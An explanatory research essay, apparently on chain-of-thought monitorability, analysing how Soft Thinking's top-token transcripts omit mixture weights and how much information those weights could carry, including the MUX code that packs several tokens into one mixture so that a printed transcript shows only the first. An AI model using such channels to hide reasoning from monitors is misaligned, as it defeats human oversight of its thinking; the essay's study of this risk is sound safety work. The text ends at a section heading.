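# Information hidden in the mixture weights of soft-token reasoning

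## What is soft-token reasoning, and what does its readable transcript leave out?

In soft-token reasoning, each step of a language model's reasoning is a weighted average of word vectors instead of a word. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposed a version that works on existing models without further training. People who want to follow the reasoning usually print only the word with the largest weight at each step. The resulting transcript looks like ordinary English, but it omits the other words in each average and all the weights. Developers and outside researchers read AI models' written reasoning to catch mistakes and misconduct, but they cannot tell from this transcript alone whether the omitted information affected what the model did next.

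A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first converts each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training (several thousand numbers in a large model). A stack of layers, often several dozen, then transforms these vectors. Each layer's output vector at a given position in the text is called a hidden state, and a mechanism called attention lets each layer draw on hidden states from earlier positions. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into next-token probabilities, which are all positive and sum to one.

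In ordinary use, a sampling program then picks one token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, and the model takes that token's embedding as its next input. A token fed in this way is called a hard token. A chain of thought is a sequence of hard tokens in which a model works through a problem before answering, and it can run to thousands of tokens on difficult problems.

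Shannon entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread across tokens. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is the sum of −pₖ log₂ pₖ over all tokens, in bits. It is zero when one token has all the probability, one bit when two tokens share it equally, and log₂ n bits when n tokens share it equally.

### How Soft Thinking works

Soft Thinking doesn't change the model's parameters, only how one step's probabilities become the next step's input. The model computes its next-token probabilities as usual. Nearly every token in the vocabulary gets a tiny probability, so the program truncates the list, keeping only the few most probable tokens and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Zhang and colleagues first limited the list to 30 tokens and to those that together cover 95 per cent of the probability, then tried stricter limits. Fifteen tokens worked best for QwQ-32B, an open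 reasoning model from the Chinese developer Qwen, and ten worked best for two models from DeepSeek.

The rescaled probabilities are the mixture weights. The program multiplies each surviving token's embedding by its weight and adds up the results:

s = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

Here eₖ is the embedding of token k and pₖ is its mixture weight. The vector s is the soft token, which the model takes as input in place of a hard token's embedding. The cycle repeats until the most likely token at some step is the marker that closes the reasoning, or until an early-stopping rule ends it after a run of confident steps. The model then writes its answer in hard tokens.

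Temperature also affects the weights. Zhang and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.6, dividing the scores by 0.6 before the softmax. This sharpens the distribution, so that a two-to-one ratio between two tokens' probabilities becomes about 3.2 to one. The mixture therefore gives the most likely token more weight than the model's unadjusted probabilities would.

A small example with invented numbers makes the procedure concrete. Suppose a model is multiplying 43 by 34 in parts, and the three likeliest next words are "four", "thirty" and "ten", with probabilities of 0.495, 0.315 and 0.09. All other words share the remaining 0.10. Truncation to three tokens means dividing by 0.90, which gives mixture weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. Let the three embeddings be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), two-dimensional so that the sum is easy to follow. The soft token is then

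0.55 × (1, 0) + 0.35 × (0, 1) + 0.10 × (−1, −1) = (0.45, 0.25).

Now take another step with the same three words and weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture weights ("four", "thirty", "ten") | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Soft token | (0.45, 0.25) | (0.85, 0.00) |
| Mixing entropy | 1.34 bits | 0.57 bits |
| Printed word | four | four |

Mixing entropy is the entropy of the mixture weights. The top token at each step is the one with the largest weight, and printing the top token of every soft token produces the top-token transcript. Here "four" is the top token at both steps, so a reader sees "four" twice, even though the model continues from two clearly different vectors. At the first step, the runner-up token, "thirty", has more than a third of the weight but does not appear in the transcript. In the code that Zhang and colleagues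 describe, the program also stores the top token as the step's output, so a log of token numbers would normally hold only the same text.

### Where soft tokens can lie

The embedding hull is the set of all possible weighted averages of token embeddings, known in geometry as their convex hull. For two tokens it is the line segment between them, and for three it is a triangle. For a whole vocabulary it is a many-cornered solid in as many dimensions as an embedding has numbers. Zhang and colleagues call it the continuous concept space. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which presents a method for training models on soft tokens, also describes soft tokens as confined to this hull, but cautions that a model cannot use every point in it equally well. Ordinary text supplies only individual embeddings, so a model trained only on text has had no training on the points between them. Zhang and colleagues report that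 long stretches of soft tokens can break down into repetition.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, a design built at Meta that bypasses the vocabulary and feeds the last layer's raw hidden state back as the next input. Nothing confines this state to the embedding hull, and the model has to learn to use it through staged training. A soft token is computed from the next-token probabilities, which keeps it close enough to familiar inputs for a model to use without extra training. When Zhang and colleagues fed raw hidden states to QwQ-32B without such training, it solved none of the problems in two test sets.

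Zhang and colleagues base their case for averaging on the true probability of an answer given a question, which is a sum over every chain of thought the model could have written, each weighted by its own probability. Nobody can compute that sum, since the number of chains grows exponentially with their length. Ordinary sampling picks one chain and ignores the rest. Soft Thinking replaces the sum over the first token with a single run on the average first token, then does the same for each later token. This would be exact if the probability of the answer depended linearly on each input, because the result for an average input would then equal the average of the results. Language models are far from linear, and Zhang and colleagues give no bound on the error. The derivation explains why one might hope that a soft token carries several lines of reasoning at once, but it doesn't show that it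 does.

### The reported gains and the claim of readability

Zhang and colleagues report that Soft Thinking raised the average accuracy of QwQ-32B on four mathematics and science benchmarks from 83.84 to 86.32 per cent. The two DeepSeek models gained 1.71 and 1.11 points. Soft Thinking also reduced the number of reasoning tokens by up to 22.4 per cent, with the largest reduction in the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On three programming benchmarks, the average accuracy gain was below one point for every model.

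About two thirds of QwQ-32B's gain in average accuracy comes from AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, where accuracy rose from 76.88% to 83.33%. The higher score corresponds to 25 problems solved, only one more than the model solved by always taking the most likely hard token. Zhang and colleagues also report results for the best of the stopping settings they tried, which tends to make a method look better than it is. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) later found, in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, that plain Soft Thinking did worse than sampled text. The accuracy figures alone are therefore weak evidence that the mixtures contribute anything.

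Zhang and colleagues also claim that the reasoning stays highly readable. They illustrate this with the multiplication of 43 by 34, which took 157 tokens in an ordinary chain of thought and 96 in the Soft Thinking transcript. The transcript splits 34 into 30 and 4, multiplies 43 by 4 to get 172 and by 30 to get 1,290, and adds the two. It is easy to follow, but according to the caption it shows only the top token at each step, so the readability is a property of the selected words.

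A second figure shows the leading candidates at each step with their probabilities, including those the transcript omits. The weight is spread over several tokens in the prose passages, but nearly all of it falls on one token during the arithmetic. At steps 36 and 37, the mixture contains both 4 and 30 as options for what to multiply by first, with 4 ahead, but the transcript shows only 4. The omission is harmless here because 30 appears in the next sentence and a reader would expect the choice of 4 from the printed words.

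The explanation for the gains is hard to reconcile with the claim of readability. If Soft Thinking helps because each step carries several continuations forward, then later steps depend on tokens that the transcript omits. If the transcript is a sufficient account, then the runner-up tokens had little effect and the gains must have some other source, such as stopping earlier. Zhang and colleagues make both claims but do not test either by removing the runner-up tokens and measuring the effect.

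### What counts as leakage

Leakage, in the sense that matters here, requires three things together:

1. The soft token contains the information.
2. Later steps use it, so that the model's behaviour would differ without it.
3. The top-token transcript does not show it.

The invented example above meets the first and third conditions because the vector includes a weight of 0.35 on "thirty" and the transcript shows only "four". It counts as leakage only if it also meets the second. A model that treated (0.45, 0.25) and (0.85, 0.00) alike would leak nothing at that step, even if a mathematician could extract information from the difference.

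One comparison in *Soft Thinking* gives limited evidence about this second condition. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the weighted average with a plain average of the embeddings of the five most likely tokens, QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 83.33 to 6.66 per cent. The model therefore depends heavily on the weights. But equal weighting removes the top token's lead, so a model that used only the top token would fail in the same way. The result leaves open whether the runner-up tokens carry anything useful in a normal mixture.

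The third condition requires a reader who lacks the information. Plain Soft Thinking makes no random choices while it reasons, so anyone with the prompt, the model and the exact settings could in principle rerun it and recover every weight. "Missing" therefore means missing for a reader who has only the text, whether a person or a second AI model that checks the first one's reasoning. A monitor looking for bad intent in a chain of thought is usually in this position, and the transcript helps only to the extent that it fairly reflects what drives the model.

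### What an ordinary chain of thought already leaves out

The transcript of hard-token reasoning is also incomplete. Attention gives each new position access to hidden states at earlier positions, and the transcript leaves these out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, describes written reasoning as an incomplete representation of what a model computes, but still recommends monitoring it. Since both kinds of reasoning involve computation that the transcript omits, the fair comparison is between a model reasoning in soft tokens and the same model reasoning in hard ones.

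The two differ in how far back a result can travel. In a standard model, a layer can draw only on what lower layers produced at earlier positions. Suppose layer 40 of a 64-layer model computes an intermediate result at one position. At the next position, layers 41 and above can use that result, and one position later, layer 42 can use what layer 41 produced from it. The result can only move up the stack as it moves along the text, so after at most 24 such moves there are no higher layers left to use it. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) call such states "depth-frozen" and point out that the top layer's output never enters the store of past states that attention draws on.

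A last-layer result can get back to the first layer only through the printed token. Wang and colleagues put the capacity of this route at no more than log₂ of the vocabulary size, which is about 17 bits per step for a vocabulary of 150,000. Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring on this bottleneck. They argue that a long enough series of dependent reasoning steps has to pass through the written text at some point, because the model has nowhere else to keep its intermediate results while it works on them further.

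A soft token carries more information from the model's last layer back to its first than a hard token does. The last layer's rating of each surviving candidate returns to the first layer as part of the average, and every layer can then process it again. In a hard-token chain, the program picks one token and discards the ratings. Later steps can still attend to the lower-layer states that produced the ratings, but the ratings themselves do not return to the first layer. Relative to this baseline, a soft token's leakage is the information beyond its top token that it returns to the first layer and that later steps use.

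### The worry about unreadable reasoning

People who worry about this kind of design see the narrow path as a largely accidental safeguard. Models learned to write by imitating human text, so what they pass through that path tends to be language people understand. Korbak and colleagues warn that models that reason in continuous vectors might not need to put any of their thoughts into words, and would then lose the safety advantage of a chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) raises a similar concern, that feeding opaque states back into a model could rapidly make its reasoning much harder to monitor.

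*Reflections on Neuralese*, an essay prompted by Coconut, argues that translating neuralese (an informal name for reasoning in vectors that nobody can read) back into tokens must lose the information that makes it useful. A standard model projects its last hidden state onto the vocabulary and then samples a token, and these two steps discard nearly everything in the hidden state. Neuralese vectors skip both steps and are useful because of what they retain. The argument applies only partly to soft tokens, which skip the sampling but keep the projection, so a list of words with percentages describes the fed-back vector completely. The top-token transcript leaves out most of that list, but the list exists, whereas a Coconut vector has no equivalent.

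One measure of risk depends heavily on whether such a list counts as readable. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through a state that people can interpret. The count restarts whenever a step prints a readable token, so without readable tokens it grows for as long as the reasoning lasts. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) applies a variant of this measure to Soft Thinking and classifies its mixtures as not readable text, because a model learned in training what it means for a word to come next in a sentence, while a blend of plausible next words has no counterpart in natural language. Under that rule, the depth equals that of one pass through the model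 multiplied by the number of reasoning steps. QwQ-32B's correct AIME solutions under Soft Thinking averaged 10,627 tokens, so the multiplier would be around ten thousand if nearly all of those were reasoning. This figure describes what the design permits and doesn't show whether a model uses that capacity.

The subject drew wide attention in September 2026, when a news report suggested that Astra, a new model from OpenAI, had an architecture that would make its reasoning harder to monitor. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought this might, if true, be the worst single development for AI safety so far. According to the reports, Astra may run through its layers several times before it prints a token, a different mechanism from feeding back mixtures of tokens. Sheffield and colleagues report that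 OpenAI's chief scientist has since put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

However, *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) finds that reasoning in continuous vectors is not necessarily harder to monitor than written reasoning. The result varied with the task and the monitor. Training monitors on translations of the hidden reasoning closed the gap between the two for mathematics, but not for question answering.

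*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies a case closer to soft tokens. DiffusionGemma is a Google DeepMind model that drafts a whole block of text and revises it over many rounds. Between rounds it passes along a draft in hard tokens, together with probability-weighted averages of token embeddings, computed by the same formula as in Soft Thinking. The model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding standard model if these averages are treated as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are treated as readable. The model's scores did not fall when Engels and colleagues kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position and flattened the probabilities of all the others, or when they kept only tokens with a probability above 0.03. Under the second rule, most of the remaining tokens were recognisable guesses at the final text. This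 supports the view that mixtures can be legible, at least in a model trained with them, to a reader who sees every token above the threshold. A top-token transcript shows only one token at each position.

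## How much information could the weights hold in principle?

QwQ-32B has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so a hard token carries at most 17.2 bits. Text would reach this limit only if every token were equally likely at every point. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit for a written chain of N tokens at N times log₂ of the vocabulary size, and notes that grammar and meaning keep the real figure substantially lower.

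A soft token has no such limit. Suppose a mixture contains only "four" and "thirty", with more than half of the weight on "four". The transcript shows "four" whether its weight is 0.6 or 0.6 followed by the ten digits of a telephone number. Each weight gives a different point on the line segment between the two embeddings, and a segment contains infinitely many points. In exact arithmetic, the digits could continue indefinitely and encode the text of a whole library. The embedding hull restricts where a soft token can lie, but infinitely many soft tokens inside it share the same top token.

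Several things limit how much information the mixture weights can hold. Computers store numbers to a fixed precision, a model's last layer can produce only some mixtures, and the layers that process a mixture may not respond to small differences in its weights. Noise, which some methods add on purpose, would limit the information further.

### Counting distinguishable vectors

To put a number on capacity, one counts the signals that a receiver could tell apart and takes the logarithm. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, do this for continuous input vectors. If each vector has d_eff coordinates that vary independently, and the receiver can distinguish B values of each, then m vectors can carry

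m × d_eff × log₂ B bits,

against n × log₂ of the vocabulary size for n hard tokens. Chen and colleagues arrive at the same kind of bound for T reasoning steps of g vectors each: T × g × d × B_eff bits, where d is the number of coordinates and B_eff the number of reliable bits in each.

*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) calculates that a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times the roughly 15 bits it assigns to a hard token. This calculation counts every bit of storage as useful, and it applies to a raw hidden state, which can lie anywhere in its vector space.

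Liu and colleagues' formula assumes that every combination of coordinate values can occur, but many combinations fall outside a hull. A simple shape shows roughly how much this reduces capacity. The triangle with corners at the origin and at 1 on each axis fills half of the square around it, the corresponding solid fills a sixth of a cube, and the version in d dimensions fills one part in 1 × 2 × … × d. With 2,560 dimensions and an evenly spaced grid of 65,536 values per coordinate, this shape contains about 2^15,700 of the grid's 2^40,960 points. On these assumptions, the constraint removes more than 60 per cent of the bits but leaves about 900 times the capacity of a hard token. The true figure would differ because a real vocabulary has about sixty times as many corners as this model has dimensions.

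Real embeddings also vary appreciably in fewer directions than their number of coordinates suggests. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) found that the embedding matrices of several language models had an effective rank, roughly the number of such directions, considerably lower than the maximum. A hull built from such embeddings is thin in many directions, and rounding would erase small differences along those directions first.

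None of these counts measures how much information a model actually sends. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to reason in hidden vectors, using only the final answer as the training signal. It did no better than a version that answered with no intermediate steps, although the vectors had thousands of bits of unused capacity. Liu and colleagues had more success on a different task, training a small model to compress web-search results into a few vectors, which a second, unmodified model then read in place of the text. Total token use fell by 70 to 89 per cent and the answers improved. So a language model can take in a good deal of information through input vectors that match no word, at least when another model has learned to produce them. However, Liu and colleagues' vectors were not confined to the embedding hull.

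### How much of the hidden state survives the averaging

The capacity of a soft token also depends on how much of the last layer's hidden state the softmax and averaging preserve. The calculation is short, but Zhang and colleagues do not include it.

Let h be the hidden state that the model uses to score tokens, a vector of d numbers. The matrix W has one row per token, and the product Wh gives the scores. The matrix E also has one row per token, and its rows are the embeddings. With temperature T, and with every token kept, the mixture weights and the soft token are

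p = softmax(Wh/T) and s = Eᵀp.

Now change h slightly. Each score shifts, and each token's probability moves in proportion to its current size and to how far its score shifted relative to the average shift. Collecting these effects gives the Jacobian, the matrix that converts a small change in h into the resulting change in s:

J = (1/T) Eᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W.

Here diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The same matrix is easier to read as a sum over tokens:

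J = (1/T) × the sum over k of pₖ (eₖ − s)(wₖ − w̄)ᵀ,

where wₖ is token k's row of W and w̄ is the probability-weighted average of those rows. Each token contributes one direction in which the soft token can move, towards or away from that token's embedding.

The rank of J is the number of independent directions in which s responds to h. With the whole vocabulary in the mixture, there are about 152,000 terms for a few thousand dimensions, so J has full rank unless the numbers in E and W line up in a special way. Every small change in h then changes s, and in exact arithmetic someone who knew h approximately could recover it exactly from s. The soft token therefore re-encodes the hidden state, and in this idealised case staying inside the embedding hull loses no information compared with feeding back h itself, as Coconut does.

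A stronger result holds for models that use the same matrix for E and W. Zhang and colleagues note that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters typically do this, while larger ones keep the two separate. With a shared matrix, the map from h to s is the map from the parameters of an exponential family to its mean. *Exponential Families and Graphical Models* states that this map is one-to-one as long as the representation has no redundant directions, and that it covers the whole interior of the hull. The theorem allows h to be any vector, whereas a real model normalises h to a roughly fixed size and so reaches only part of the interior. Two different states still never produce the same soft token. For a large model with separate matrices, the rank argument rules out collisions between neighbouring states but not between distant ones.

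*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, for almost all parameter settings, different input texts lead to different hidden states. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the next-token probabilities, which are the mixture weights before truncation. It also cites separate work that recovers prompts from real models' probabilities. In exact arithmetic, the full list of weights from a single step would therefore identify everything the model had read.

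The proof guarantees that two different texts give different vectors, but the difference could be far too small for any computer to store. A vector of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers has at most 2^40,960 values, and there are more possible texts of 2,400 tokens than that, so some of them must share a vector. Attention already gives later steps access to the earlier text, so a re-encoded h adds only the result of the last layers' computation.

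### Truncation, confidence and rounding

Soft Thinking truncates the vocabulary to k tokens, so the sum for J has only k terms. The weighted sum of the directions eₖ − s is zero because s is the weighted average of the embeddings. At most k − 1 of the directions can therefore be independent, which limits the rank of J to k − 1. The soft token responds to h in at most 14 directions with the 15 tokens that worked best for QwQ-32B, and in at most nine with the ten that worked best for the DeepSeek models.

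Those 14 numbers are the gaps between the surviving tokens' scores. The rest of the hidden state, which contains several thousand numbers, affects the soft token only by determining which tokens survive. Even after this large reduction, a soft token can hold more information than a hard one. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, 14 directions with only three distinguishable values each would give 22 bits, not counting the information in which 15 tokens are present.

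The cut depends on how the number of mixed items compares with the number of dimensions. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) replaces the vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens with 12,000 to 24,000 learned categories. A typical embedding has only a few thousand dimensions, so the smaller list alone would not impose a rank limit. The categories don't correspond to words, so a mixture of them has no top token to print.

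Confidence shrinks the channel further. With two tokens in the mixture, one of them with weight p, the Jacobian reduces to

J = (1/T) p(1 − p) (e₁ − e₂)(w₁ − w₂)ᵀ.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the two tokens have equal weight and falls towards zero as one token's weight approaches 1. Each time the factor halves, the soft token determines h one bit less precisely.

| Weight of the top token | p(1 − p) | Bits of precision lost relative to a tie |
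|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 4.7 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 11.3 |

Lowering the temperature makes the soft token more sensitive to h when the leading scores are close, but less sensitive when one score is well ahead. At a tie, Zhang and colleagues' setting of 0.6 gives greater sensitivity than a temperature of 1 because of the factor 1/T. When the leading score is 3 points ahead, the same setting raises the top token's weight from 0.953 to 0.993 and reduces the sensitivity to about a quarter of its value at a temperature of 1.

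In exact arithmetic even a very small response preserves everything, but real hardware rounds. Many large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about two to three significant decimal digits. Suppose the top token has a weight of 0.999 and the runner-up 0.001, and in one coordinate the top token's embedding is 0.5 and the runner-up's is 0.3. The exact mixture there is about 0.4998, which bfloat16 rounds to 0.5, the same value the top token would give alone. In another coordinate the top token has 0.01 and the runner-up 0.3. The mixture is now about 0.0103, which is nearly five bfloat16 steps above 0.01, because the format spaces small numbers more closely. Rounding therefore erases a low-weight runner-up first in the coordinates where the top token's own values are large, and may leave it detectable in others.

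Such low-weight runners-up matter because real mixtures often put most of their weight on one token. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) found that soft tokens from Soft Thinking pointed, on average, in nearly the same direction as the embedding of their top token. The idealised counts of thousands of bits are therefore a poor guide to a typical step.

### Many weight vectors, one point

The next reasoning step receives the soft token, not the list of weights that produced it. Different lists of weights can produce the same soft token, because there are far more tokens than dimensions. In the two-dimensional example above, "four", "thirty" and "ten" had the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Add a fourth word, "three", with the embedding (0, 0). An equal mixture of the first three words averages to (0, 0), and so does "three" alone. A log of the weights would show a three-way tie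 in one case and complete certainty in the other, but the model would continue in the same way.

With a full vocabulary, many different sets of weights can produce the same soft token. The weights have 151,999 free values, since they must sum to one, and a point in 2,560 dimensions fixes only 2,560 of them. Differences among weights that average to the same point cannot influence the next step through the soft token, so they do not count as leakage. However, someone monitoring the model who saves only the soft tokens cannot in general tell which words went into them. Anyone who needs the weights has to record them when the model computes them.

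There are two exceptions. The first is a model that shares one matrix between input and output and keeps the whole vocabulary. Its weights have the highest entropy of all those that average to the given point, as *Exponential Families and Graphical Models* explains, so a reader could find them by solving an optimisation problem. The second, which is more relevant to Soft Thinking, is a mixture truncated to at most 15 tokens. In exact arithmetic, only one such list of tokens and weights almost always produces a given average. If two different lists did, subtracting one from the other would give an exact relation among at most 30 embeddings, with coefficients that sum to zero. Thirty vectors in thousands of dimensions almost never satisfy such a relation unless two tokens have identical embeddings. Finding the list afterwards would take a laborious search, so it is easier to store the 15 token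 numbers and 15 weights at each step.

This uniqueness also means that a message written into the weights of a few tokens survives the averaging and reaches the next step.

### A code that stores several tokens in one mixture

*MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit code of this kind. It turns a short span of text into a single set of mixture weights from which a reader can recover every token in order. The name is short for multiplexing, the engineering term for sending several signals over one line.

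Each position in the span has a fixed weight, and a token receives the weight of the position where it stands. If a token appears more than once, its weights add up. One simple choice halves the weight from each position to the next and rescales the total to one. Take "5+3=8" and assume that each symbol is one token. The five weights are

- "5": 16/31
- "+": 8/31
- "3": 4/31
- "=": 2/31
- "8": 1/31

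Sorting the tokens from heaviest to lightest recovers "5+3=8". If each token had a weight of one fifth, all 120 orderings of the five symbols would produce the same mixture, so the order could not be recovered.

Repeated tokens need more care, because the mixture shows only a token's total. In "3+3" the position weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The token "3" stands in the first and third positions and receives 4/7 + 1/7 = 5/7, while "+" receives 2/7. To decode, a reader asks which positions could add up to 5/7. Only the first and third do, so "3" goes there and "+" takes the second. The possible arrangements of these symbols all come out differently:

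| Span | Halving weights | Equal weights | Top token with halving weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | "3": 5/7, "+": 2/7 | "3": 2/3, "+": 1/3 | 3 |
| 33+ | "3": 6/7, "+": 1/7 | "3": 2/3, "+": 1/3 | 3 |
| +33 | "+": 4/7, "3": 3/7 | "3": 2/3, "+": 1/3 | + |

The general requirement, which Suleymanzade and colleagues call subset-sum separation, is that no two different sets of positions have the same total weight. Equivalently, multiplying each position's weight by −1, 0 or 1 and adding the results gives zero only if every multiplier is zero. In Proposition 3, they state that, for a known span length and a vocabulary of at least two tokens, the original span is recoverable from the mixture if and only if the weights meet this requirement.

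If the weights pass, each token's total matches only one set of positions, so the totals together determine which token is in every position. If they fail, two different sets of positions, A and B, have the same total. Consider one span with "x" at the positions in A and "y" everywhere else, and another with "x" at the positions in B and "y" everywhere else. The spans differ, but each token has the same total in both, so they produce the same mixture and no reader could tell which span it came from.

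Halving is one way to make each weight a fixed fraction ρ of the one before. Suleymanzade and colleagues show that any rational ρ between 0 and 1 gives different mixtures to different spans of the same length, however long the spans are. If two spans had the same mixture, ρ would have to solve a polynomial equation whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1, and the only non-zero rational numbers that can solve such an equation are 1 and −1. Irrational values can fail. If ρ is the inverse of the golden ratio, about 0.618, the second and third weights add up to exactly the first, so "3++" and "+33" both become an even split between "3" and "+".

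Five tokens from a vocabulary of 152,000 can hold up to 5 × 17.2 = 86 bits. If each weight is half the previous one, the first token always has more than half of the total weight, so the top-token transcript shows only that token and omits the other four, which hold up to 69 bits. This figure assumes that the model can produce the weights for every possible five-token span. The proposition doesn't establish this, because it covers only the weights and not the layer that computes them.

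Finite precision limits the length of the spans. Suleymanzade and colleagues show that decoding works if the rounding error is less than half the smallest gap between two different mixtures. Their default is ρ = 0.9, which spreads the weight more evenly than halving but leaves smaller gaps. In float32, this test guarantees recovery for spans of up to 11 tokens, the longest in their experiments, but not 12. With halving weights, it guarantees recovery of up to 18 tokens in float32, or about 310 bits, but only four in bfloat16. The test is conservative, so longer spans may also be recoverable.

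### What MUX's trained models learned

Suleymanzade and colleagues wanted a training target for models that reason in continuous vectors, not a way to hide information. They cut written solutions into spans, usually one calculation each, and encoded each span as a mixture. The model produces six hidden vectors before it answers. During training, its usual output layer converts each vector into probabilities over the vocabulary, and the training procedure penalises any difference between those probabilities and the encoded span.

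MUX scored higher than earlier methods for reasoning in continuous vectors in all 32 of the mathematical comparisons, which covered four models and four test sets. It beat models trained on written reasoning in 15. The results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, show where it fell short:

| Model | Written reasoning, accuracy | MUX, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44.1% | 48.1% |
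| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.6% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.5% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 68.1% |

MUX used about 2.4 times fewer reasoning tokens on this version of the data, whose written solutions are already terse.

Recording the order of the tokens made only a modest difference. On GSM8K, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 57.2 per cent using weights with ρ = 0.9 and 54.2 per cent using equal weights, which lose the order. Suleymanzade and colleagues suggest that a model can often guess the order of a calculation from its symbols. For example, there is little doubt about how to order 60, 2, 30, a division sign and an equals sign. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence for putting several tokens into one vector than for using the exact code.

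They also tested what the trained vectors contained by converting each one into probabilities and listing the five most likely tokens. On the 1-billion-parameter model, these lists included 68.6 per cent of the tokens in the corresponding spans, compared with 12.5 per cent for CODI, an earlier method that doesn't train each vector on a particular span. This is good evidence that the vectors hold several readable tokens at once. But a token counts as found wherever it appears among the five, so the measure doesn't check whether the probabilities preserve the tokens' order. Nearly a third of the tokens were also missing, so the trained model only approximates the lossless code.

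The evidence that the model uses these vectors when it answers is weaker. At the words leading up to the answer, the last layer's attention to them was higher in MUX than in CODI for 85.1 per cent of the problems. But each vector received on average only 0.63 times the attention it would have received if attention were spread evenly over the text. Stronger evidence comes from training, where accuracy on GSM8K rose from 32.7 to 48.2 per cent as the number of vectors trained on encoded spans increased from zero to six.

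The clearest use of several tokens at once was in search problems. In one, the task is to find the smallest non-negative total that can be made by putting a plus or minus sign in front of each of four numbers. A very small model trained with MUX solved 99.6 per cent of these, compared with 84.6 per cent for one trained on written reasoning. The MUX model had too few steps to try the combinations one after another. Its five most likely tokens at each step covered 90.4 per cent of the partial sums reachable at that step, compared with 13.6 per cent for Coconut. The order of the partial sums does not matter, so equal weights are enough to represent the set.

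All of these models differ from Soft Thinking because MUX uses mixtures only as training targets. When the trained model reasons, it feeds its hidden vectors back directly, as Coconut does, so they need not stay within the embedding hull. *MUX* proves that mixture weights can encode whole spans of text, but its experiments do not show a model sending such spans through soft tokens.

A model restricted to soft tokens would have to produce scores that fit the code. At a temperature of 0.6, halving weights require each token's score to be 0.42 below the previous one, with the scores of all other tokens far lower. Zhang and colleagues' default cut-off at 95 per cent of the probability would then remove the 8 from "5+3=8" before the next step, because the first four tokens already cover 96.8 per cent. With ρ = 0.9, all five tokens would be kept, but neighbouring scores would have to differ by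 only 0.06.

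## Do a real model's probabilities contain more than the likeliest word?

Soft Thinking takes its mixture weights from a model's next-token probabilities. Security researchers have studied the same probabilities for language model inversion, the task of working out hidden text from a model's output. Companies that sell access to a language model often place a hidden prompt before the customer's text, and some also show customers the model's next-token probabilities. If a prompt can be recovered from the probabilities but not from the most likely word, the remaining probabilities hold information that a top-token transcript omits.

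### Recovering a prompt from a single step

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, introduced the task and trained a second network, the inverter, to perform it. Their main target was Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For each of 2.33 million instruction prompts, they recorded Llama's probabilities for the first token after the prompt. The inverter, a text model called T5-base with 222 million parameters, received the logarithms of all 32,000 probabilities, split into 42 blocks so that it could process them like a 42-word sentence. From these it learned to write out the prompt.

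On instructions held back from training, the inverter reproduced 26.6 per cent of the prompts word for word, and 23.4 per cent when the target was the chat version of Llama 2. Many of the other reconstructions were close. Exact recovery fell to between 6 and 11 per cent on two collections of prompts unlike the training data. A comparison inverter given text sampled from the chat model instead of probabilities recovered no prompt exactly, although it often got many of the words right.

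A simpler experiment suggests that much of the extra information is in the probabilities of tokens the model is very unlikely to choose. Morris and colleagues replaced one word near the start of a Wikipedia passage with a synonym and compared the model's probabilities at later positions with and without the change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives most weight to likely tokens, could fall to zero as the distance from the changed word grew. But when they stored the probabilities as 16-bit numbers and counted the bits that differed, they still found a difference.

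Soft Thinking discards most of those tokens, so this result doesn't carry over to it directly.

### What remains after truncation

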